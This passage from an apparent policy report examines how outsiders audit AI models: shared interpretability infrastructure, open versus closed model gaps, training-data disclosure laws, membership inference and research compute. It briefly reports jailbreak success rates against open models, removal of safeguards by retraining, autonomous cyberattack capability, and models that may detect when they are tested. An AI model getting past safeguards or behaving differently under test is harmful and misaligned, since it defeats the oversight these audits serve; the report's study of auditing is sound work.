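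A researcher using NDIF writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a free program called NNsight. For example, the researcher might record the activations at the fortieth layer while the model processes a CV, set some of them to zero, and see how the model's rating of the candidate changes. NNsight turns these steps into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs the operations on its own copy of the model and returns the results. Because the experiment is separate from the running model, many researchers can share one copy.

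Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and NDIF's *The Fabric* advertises it as free for research. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The service hosts models including the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says others are available on demand, including checkpoints. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version with the same design, so that experiments can move between the two. These services let people without a computing cluster run white-box tests, but only on open models.

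### Models that change or disappear

A company's interface is much less stable. Suppose a researcher tries an audit method on a chatbot in March and finds twelve faults, and a colleague repeats the audit in June and finds four. The method may be unreliable, or the company may have fixed eight faults, and neither researcher can tell which. The substitutions and mid-test updates that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe could cause the same confusion within a week.

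Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured a change of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions to programmers under dated names.

Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can make such a comparison. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used, and it kept the model available to researchers only after they protested. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Old tests could then in principle be repeated, but the promise does not commit Anthropic to letting outsiders run them.

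### Carrying results over to closed models

The closed models that most people use are more capable than open ones and have extra safeguards, so an audit method that works well on Llama could fail on them.

The best open models are closer in ability to closed models than they once were. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

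Other measures give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier GLM and a DeepSeek model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap varies by type of benchmark, from four to six months on public tests to eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned some open models to the public tests.

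But for audit research, the age of the models in the test sets matters more than the age of the best open model. AuditBench relies mainly on Llama 3.3, from December 2024, and the unlearning experiment used a Llama model from April 2024. Both are about two years behind current closed models. Researchers could close much of that gap, at greater expense, by planting flaws in Kimi or Ergo, but not by using fully open models, whose makers are not all trying to keep up. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the Apertus project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

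Differences in safeguards may be harder to overcome. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques for getting past a model's safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but not on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an interest in the result. Still, a researcher who had tested those techniques only on GLM-5.3 would have badly overestimated how well they work on Claude. Some attacks developed on open models do transfer, and have worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A researcher can also put filters around an open model to imitate a commercial product, but the imitation may be poor if the researcher doesn't know how the company built its own filters.

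AuditBench's results give another reason for caution. A tool's success rate depended heavily on how the builders had altered a single Llama model, so there is little reason to expect the same rate on another company's model, which would have a different training history and a fault that nobody planted.

A method's failures on weak open models probably carry over to stronger models more reliably than its successes do. If a method misses a crude flaw in a weak model even when the tester can inspect all its internals, the method deserves little trust on a stronger model that the tester can reach only through an interface. This is only a rule of thumb, because stronger models can be easier to audit in some respects. For example, many of them write out their reasoning before answering, and a method that reads this reasoning would have little to analyze in Llama 3.3.

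Researchers can use families of models in several sizes to study directly whether an audit's miss rate rises with size. They could, for example, plant the same flaw in all five Olmicro models. Ai2 fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of the four smaller models and predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. But that prediction extended only from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters, and it concerned an average score on ordinary tasks. Extending a trend in miss rates to a model with a trillion parameters would be much riskier, particularly if the larger model can detect when it is being tested.

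### The misuse objection

Publishing weights also gives them to people who want to do harm, and a developer cannot take them back. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help, and they judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, when the browser's makers had published the code of the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Stronger safeguards would offer only limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

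Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. In a July 2024 report, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That conclusion came before open models could do what GLM-5.3 does, so it offers limited reassurance about current releases. Even so, by September 2026 the US government had debated a general ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

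The objection is much weaker for the models that audit researchers mostly use. A 2.7-billion-parameter research model adds little to what an attacker can already download, even if its developers publish its data and checkpoints. But results from small models are the least certain to carry over to large closed ones, so better tests of audit methods will sometimes require models that are more dangerous to publish.

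A delay before release could ease the conflict. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The developer of a strong open model could likewise give defenders access for some months before publishing the weights. Audit researchers would lose little by waiting, since their main test sets already rely on models about two years old.

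## Access to training data

Meta lets anyone download Llama's weights but does not publish a list of the books, websites or exam questions it used to train the model. Without that information, it is hard to determine whether test questions leaked into the training data, whose work the developer used, whether the data includes illegal or private material, and where a particular behaviour came from. Tests of the finished model can provide clues to all four questions but seldom settle them.

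If a model's training data included the questions and answers from a published test, its score may reflect recall more than ability. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a popular school-level test. Some models did worse on the new problems than on the published ones, which suggested that the published problems had leaked into their training data. A search of that data would have shown directly whether the problems were there. To measure how much they raised a model's score, researchers would have to train a copy of the model without them.

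*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches questions like these to the minimum disclosure needed to answer each one.

| Question | Least disclosure needed | How an outsider could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data include personal information at all? | A written description | A regulator may need the data, or may have to rely on complaints |
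| Is a particular person, book or test question in the data? | A yes-or-no search of the data | Only by examining the data itself |
| Did the developer have licences for the data? | Licensing records | Mostly through complaints from owners |
| Does the data represent the population? | A large random sample, or all of it | By analysing the sample |

No law that Shen and colleagues reviewed gives people the yes-or-no search. They also warn that a lopsided dataset does not always produce a biased model, because the developer can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training. An auditor who finds a bias in the data therefore still has to test for it in the system. Balanced data does not guarantee a fair model either.

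### Published datasets and search tools

The most open way to provide access to training data is to publish it. *Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token dataset that was released for research and used to train a small OLMo model. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 19,000 years to finish it, so a dataset of this size is of little use without a way to search it.

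*Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine for this purpose, built on a structure called a suffix array. The text "the cat sat on the mat", for example, has six suffixes, one starting at each word, from the full text to "cat sat on the mat" and eventually just "mat". The engine sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions. The two suffixes that begin with "the" are then next to each other. In the same way, all occurrences of any phrase in a dataset are in one block of the sorted list. To find the block, the engine looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes a little over 40 steps.

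The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a dataset of that size, and it can stay on ordinary solid-state disks. On a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine took under 20 milliseconds on average to count the occurrences of a phrase.

A researcher can check for leaked test questions by searching such an index for each one. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the index to trace a model's answer back to the training data. For every position in the answer, the system first finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the data. This takes only one search per position. The system looks up the whole remainder of the answer, which is almost never in the data, and finds where that text would have been in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with the text it looked up.

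The system then drops matches contained in longer ones. To find the most distinctive of the rest, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match, so long matches with rare words score lowest. It keeps the lowest-scoring matches, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation. The main part of this process took 4.5 seconds per answer on average, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model.

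In one example, the model answered a 2024 mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found a line of its working word for word in the data from the last stage of training. The line was a standard calculation that could appear in many solutions, so the match does not prove that the problem had leaked. Liu and colleagues say that a matching document should not be treated as the cause of an answer. To establish a cause, a researcher would have to remove the document and retrain the model.

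Exact matching also misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. This happened because each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a work is absent from the training data.

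### What outsiders found in open data

The best-known case of outsiders finding illegal material in a training set involves LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not download them to check. Instead, he chose candidates using scores that LAION had published with each link, which estimated how likely the image was to be unsafe. Specialist services then compared the candidates' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and child-protection experts reviewed results. The search found 3,226 suspected entries,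 of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprint matching mostly finds images that the authorities already know about, and many of the links had stopped working by then.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped to identify. Human Rights Watch had meanwhile found 170 identifiable photographs of Brazilian children, some from family blogs, after checking less than 0.0001% of the images. Removing the links did not change models that developers had already trained on the dataset.

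Thiel could search LAION's dataset only because LAION had published its links. The search led to a scandal for LAION, while developers who had collected similar images privately faced no comparable check. This gives developers a reason to keep their data closed, and better search technology would not remove that reason.

Records for openly available training data can also be inaccurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, most of them for fine-tuning. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A company that relied on those labels could unknowingly break a licence, and an auditor using the same labels could wrongly clear the company. The group corrected many labels by going back to each dataset's original authors.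 Outsiders can do the same only when they know which datasets a developer used.

### Public summaries in Europe

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, but the law in some places now requires them to describe it. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

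The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain. Developers name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and explain how they handled copyright and illegal content. They also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by size of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers need to provide little information about licensed data, and they can report the total amount of data as one of three very broad ranges.

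An illustrator whose website falls outside the top 10% can ask the developer whether it scraped the site, but the developer does not have to answer. The template also does not require a list of individual works, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rule, will not check whether a developer used a given work. In a report discussed in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the European Parliament called for an itemised list of all copyright-protected content.

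Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points covering how complete, clear and usable each was. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Microsoft document got 33% and 25%. Microsoft's answer to whether it had trained the model on public data was that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

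The AI Office gained the power to impose fines on August 2, 2026, and many more summaries appeared around that time. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Developers often named Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, without saying which edition they had used, so nobody could look up what that edition contained. The template calls for scraped domains, but no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

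By early December there were 80 summaries, and 46 models still lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Small, open developers such as Pleias and Apertus had the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+.

These grades measure the documents but give little evidence of their accuracy, since the graders had no access to the data. They are not legal verdicts, because the method also gives credit for optional details. A document can also score well while disclosing little. Bria, an image generator whose developer reports using only licensed data, scored well on a form with few questions about such data. The failure to name scraped websites, however, does not depend on how the scores were weighted.

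On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had published no summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

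### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The first draft of the bill required "a description" of the data. After industry objections, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary".

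Shen and colleagues compared the first disclosures. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories such as public data, partners' data and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic. None of the disclosures was specific enough for an author to determine whether a company had used a particular book.

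Enforcement is weaker than in Europe. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty, so the state would probably rely on its general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure could help a copyright owner bring a lawsuit that would cost the developer far more. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

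They compare these summaries with food labels, which were an early inspiration. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training data from its answers, so readers of a training-data summary have more need of someone who can inspect the data.

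### Inspection under court order

Lawsuits have given a few outsiders access to training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secured room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to leave phones and cameras outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data into them.

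*The New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI relied on machines that the company provided and controlled to search its training data. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results stored on one machine, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could not use it to show where the company had put their articles. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

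Access to training data through the courts can have consequences that public summaries do not. Evidence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. AB 2013 would not have required the company to disclose in its summary that the copies were pirated.

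However, inspection under court order is a severely limited way to test accountability mechanisms. It requires a costly lawsuit, the court restricts the search to the issues in the case, and confidentiality terms usually keep the inspectors from publishing what they see. A simple word search can also mislead them, because it misses paraphrases and translations of a work. Nor has a model that recites a passage necessarily trained on it. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models produced a passage word for word after researchers had removed it from the training data, apparently by piecing together fragments of other texts.

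### Inferring the data from the model

People without access to the data can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set. Most methods start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each successive token of the text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the developer used the text. A simple version of the test, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compares the text with others that the model has not trained on:

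M(text) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

If unseen news articles have an average loss of 3.0 and the article in question has a loss of 2.2, then M is 0.8. The tester chooses a threshold and reports every text with an M above it as a member of the training set. Computing the loss requires at least grey-box access.

Some texts are easier to predict than others. A nursery rhyme or a standard contract may have a low loss even if that copy was never in the training data. Several methods try to correct for this, for instance by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text.

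Many early experiments on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data gave promising results but had a serious flaw. Researchers needed examples of texts that were in the data and texts that were not, and for closed models they often chose them by date. They used Wikipedia articles from before the model's training as members and articles about later events as non-members. A method could then score well just by detecting the recent years and new names in the second group.

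In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested six datasets with a classifier that counted the words in each text and never consulted the model. In all six, it found strong differences between the texts that were in the training data and those that were not. A good score on such a dataset is no evidence that a method detects training, because the two groups can be separated without the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion and recommended discarding these datasets.

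*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that published methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data did little better than guessing in most settings when researchers randomly split texts into those included and those left out. It suggests two reasons. Large models are usually trained on each text only once, among trillions of tokens, which may leave little trace. The texts left out also often share long phrases with those included, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

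Fully open models make clean tests possible. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints of Pythia and Olmo models. If the developer shuffled the data before training, texts scheduled for training just before and just after a checkpoint are alike on average, but the checkpoint has trained only on the earlier ones. The training records show which texts are in each group, and a method can no longer succeed by using dates to tell the groups apart.

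A clean test can still give a misleading score. Researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training texts word for word and shows no trace of the rest. Even a method that finds every memorised text would have an AUC of only about 0.505, even though the leak could be serious for the people whose records are in that 1%. For reasons like this, *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues for using several measures instead of one.

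Two related methods have false-alarm rates that a tester can calculate, because they rely on deliberately introduced randomness. The first, which Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks whether a model trained on a published test. Many such tests list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that never trained on the file should not give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The tester compares the published order with, say, 999 random shuffles. If the model gives the published order the highest probability, a model that never trained on the file would do this by luck 1 time in 1,000. The method does not work if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the model trained on only a few of them.

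The second method requires owners of text to plan ahead. A publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide in its web pages, and later checks whether a model's loss on that string is lower than on the other 999. Shen and colleagues regard these strings as a firmer basis than ordinary membership inference for concluding that a model was trained on the text, but a developer that cleans its data carefully may filter them out. The method also doesn't work for text published before the owner began planting strings.

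### Proving what went into a model

All these methods are meant to catch a developer who will not cooperate, but Choi and colleagues ask how a cooperative developer could prove that its account of the training data is true. The developer gives an auditor a transcript of the training, containing the data in the order used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then checks the transcript for signs of forgery.

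The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer lists for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next reported checkpoint. Computer chips introduce small random differences, so the two sets of weights will not match exactly. The auditor divides the distance between them by the distance the weights moved during the stretch, averaged over the two runs, and accepts the stretch if this ratio is small. The auditor repeats only a few stretches, because repeating all of them would take as much computing power as the original training.

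Another check takes less computing power and covers every stretch of training. Choi and colleagues found that M jumps for a text just after the model trains on it, then gradually declines. The auditor can therefore sample the texts the developer lists for a stretch and see whether M rose just after the model reportedly trained on them.

The auditor can use the same effect to estimate the largest share of the listed data that the developer could have skipped. The auditor sets a threshold at the jump size that 10% of unseen texts fall below. Texts the developer used should seldom fall below it, while texts it skipped will do so about 10% of the time, like any other unseen text. If 2% of the listed texts fall below the threshold, the developer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them.

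A dishonest developer might also start from weights already trained on secret data. To prevent this, the method requires the developer to commit in advance to a random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training and caught every attack published up to then. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the checks would stop every future attack.

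Their method is poorly suited to copyright disputes because it will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few texts. It could expose a developer that hid a fifth of its data, but not one that hid a single novel. It also requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed that a public data trust use similar checks on the developers it supplies, expected commercial concerns to make developers reluctant to give such access.

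Later work has addressed parts of the problem. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to make training give identical results on different types of chip, by computing at higher precision and recording how the first machine rounded its numbers. An auditor who repeated the training could then require an exact match with the developer's results. In the same year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues developed a cryptographic method for proving that a developer had trained a model correctly on data it had committed to, without revealing the data. Proving each training step took about 15 minutes for a network of 10 million parameters. Leading language models are thousands of times larger and train for many steps, so this approach is far from practical for them.

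### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Publishing training data can harm people whose information it contains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace may make personal information and copyrighted text in the data easier to find. The material was usually on the web already, but a search tool can bring together scattered details about one person, and a copied page stays in the dataset after its owner takes down the original. Even a search that only reports whether a text is in the data can do harm, for example by confirming that the data includes someone's post to a patient support group.

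Copyright raises a similar problem, since a developer that publishes a dataset containing books is distributing those books. LAION avoided this by publishing links to images rather than the images themselves, but links stop working, so two researchers who download images from the same list a year apart get different sets. One answer to both objections is to let researchers query the data without copying it, in secure environments like those that hospitals and statistical offices already use for sensitive records.

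Trade secrecy is the objection that has reached the courts. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces the company to speak and takes its property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI as saying that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. On November 18, an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision, and it had not ruled by November 28.

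The company's argument has some force against very detailed disclosure. A competitor that knew which sources a developer found worth using, and in what proportions, could save months of experiments. But a competitor would probably learn little from a statement as general as OpenAI's or Google's. The EU's template already leaves out the exact mix of sources for this reason, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the template concedes too much to developers by accepting approximate ranges.

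A yes-or-no search would let an author check whether the training data includes a particular book while revealing very little about how the developer assembled that data. A competitor could still reconstruct much of the list of sources by sending millions of queries, so developers would probably insist on limiting the number of queries. That limit would suit authors, who know what they are looking for, but not a researcher like Thiel, who had to sift billions of entries to find material that nobody knew was there.

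## Access to computing power

Some tests of AI models need far more computing power than others. Sending a thousand short questions to a commercial chatbot through its API can cost about $15, while reading the activations of a trillion-parameter model takes more processors than most university groups have. Several governments now provide researchers with computing time, mostly for science and business and only occasionally for checking AI companies' claims.

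### What testers spend it on

The cost of a query test depends on the number of queries, their length and the model's price:

cost = queries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 10,000 questions of 500 tokens, each with a 500-token answer, cost $25 for the input and $125 for the output. A tester who asks every question ten times, to see how much the answers vary, pays $1,500.

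Agents cost far more because they work in steps, and the model usually rereads the whole record of the task at each step. If a task takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the last, for a total of 10.1 million. One attempt then costs a little over $50, and five attempts at each of 200 tasks cost over $50,000. Companies often give a large discount on text that the model has recently read. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, an attempt costs roughly $7.

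Published costs are similar. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran 21,730 attempts at agent tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. PaperBench, an OpenAI test of whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, cost about $400 per paper with the company's o1 model, or $8,000 for one pass through its 20 papers. In the AuditBench experiments, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens in each of about 11,600 investigations. At Claude Haiku 4.5's launch price of $5 per million output tokens, that output would cost about $1,500, not counting the text the agent read or the processors that ran the altered Llama models.

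Queries on this scale would account for only a modest part of the $300,000 or more that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate for an audit. Much of the rest presumably pays for people's time.

A tester who wants to read or alter a model's internals has to run a copy of it, and the copy has to fit in the processors' memory. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, holds 80 GB, so the parameters alone need at least 13 H100s. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Since H100s usually come in machines of eight, a tester would use at least two machines, with 16 processors. At an illustrative rent of $3 per processor-hour, they would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. The rent is the same whether the tester runs one experiment or a thousand, so sharing the machines through a service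 such as NDIF can make each experiment much cheaper.

Retraining takes even more memory, because the standard method stores a gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy alongside each weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion parameters need 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s. Testers can avoid most of this extra memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, as AuditBench did. Retraining can also be very short, as it was in the attacks on "unlearned" models.

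Building models with planted flaws can take the most computing time, because the tester has to train many models before examining any. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample application for 200 training runs. The applicants had found that one run took about 500 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, and they requested 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. At 500 hours per model, an experiment with ten biased hiring models and ten fair ones would need 10,000 GPU-hours, or $30,000 at the rental price assumed above.

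### The gap between universities and companies

In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's AI models in 2021 were 29 times larger on average than academic ones. Universities have since almost stopped producing leading models. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, which tracks them, identified none from academia. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months.

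Most audit research does not require training a leading model, so the number of GPUs an academic can use at once is a better measure of the gap. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four 80 GB GPUs can hold Llama 3.3's 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, with room to train an add-on, which is enough to repeat parts of AuditBench slowly. They would hold less than a third of Kimi K2, a 2025 open-weight model with a trillion parameters, even at one byte each.

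Access to computing power also differs greatly between universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national academic computing systems and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which well-equipped universities can offer more help with grant applications, win more grants and become better equipped.

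Even inside AI companies, safety research gets a small share of the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. The estimate is very rough because Anthropic based it on best-effort labels for a single week. But 6% of a leading company's research compute is probably far more than any university group can use.

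### The US National AI Research Resource

In 2020 Congress ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NTIA later urged the government to fund. The plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with a new $750 million investment every two years to keep them up to date. An independent operator would get $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force said the resource could open up new work in areas including AI auditing, testing and evaluation.

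Antypas and Suarez (2024) told applicants in July 2024, in *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview*, that Congress had appropriated no money for the NAIRR. Congress had still not fully authorised or funded it in June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF) had started a pilot in January 2024, using time on existing supercomputers and contributions from companies. NSF lists pledges of $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia, most of it computing time.

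Donated computing can be substantial, but it may not last. NVIDIA gave each project that used its cloud at least four DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine had eight GPUs, so a researcher could have run a trillion-parameter model. But *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds were "on pause" by January 2026. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had expected donations to be unreliable, but public funding can also be withdrawn. NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the cancelled grants included work on detecting deepfakes.

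#### Who may apply, and how

Applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Universities, non-profits and public agencies qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Most of the machines are open to people who are not US citizens. A non-profit newsroom or advocacy group could apply, but a freelance journalist working alone or a university in Kenya or Brazil could not. Users must finish within 12 months and make their results public.

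Applicants submit a project description of up to three pages, showing how they calculated the amount of computing time they need. Review rounds are roughly monthly. At least two reviewers assess each application, including whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, whether the method is feasible and whether the team has the right experience. A committee then assigns successful projects to machines and may change the amount of time. Applicants receive a decision within three months and get access one to three weeks later. A quicker route gives a decision in two weeks and offers a small amount of time on one system for up to three months. This helps newcomers, because reviewers of larger requests look for evidence that a team has already worked at a similar scale.

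Accurate cost estimates matter in requests for computing power, although reviewers may not check every sum. Michael and Middelkoop label one request "excellent" that asks for 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month from GPT-4o. The applicants put the cost at $1,335 a month, but at the model's old prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the correct figure is $1,375.

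This timetable is reasonable for testing an audit method on open models. It is much too slow for a tester who gets a week with an unreleased model, as outside evaluators did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, unless the tester already has an allocation.

Applicants who want to study a company's product also risk alerting the company in advance, because the matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources. Dahan and colleagues explain that applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can have their proposals hidden from the companies. Applicants who need donated access to a company's model do not have this option.

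#### Demand and supply

In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s. Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October, accounted for 87.5% of the total. The computing time allocated to AI projects would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Meta had said it intended to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

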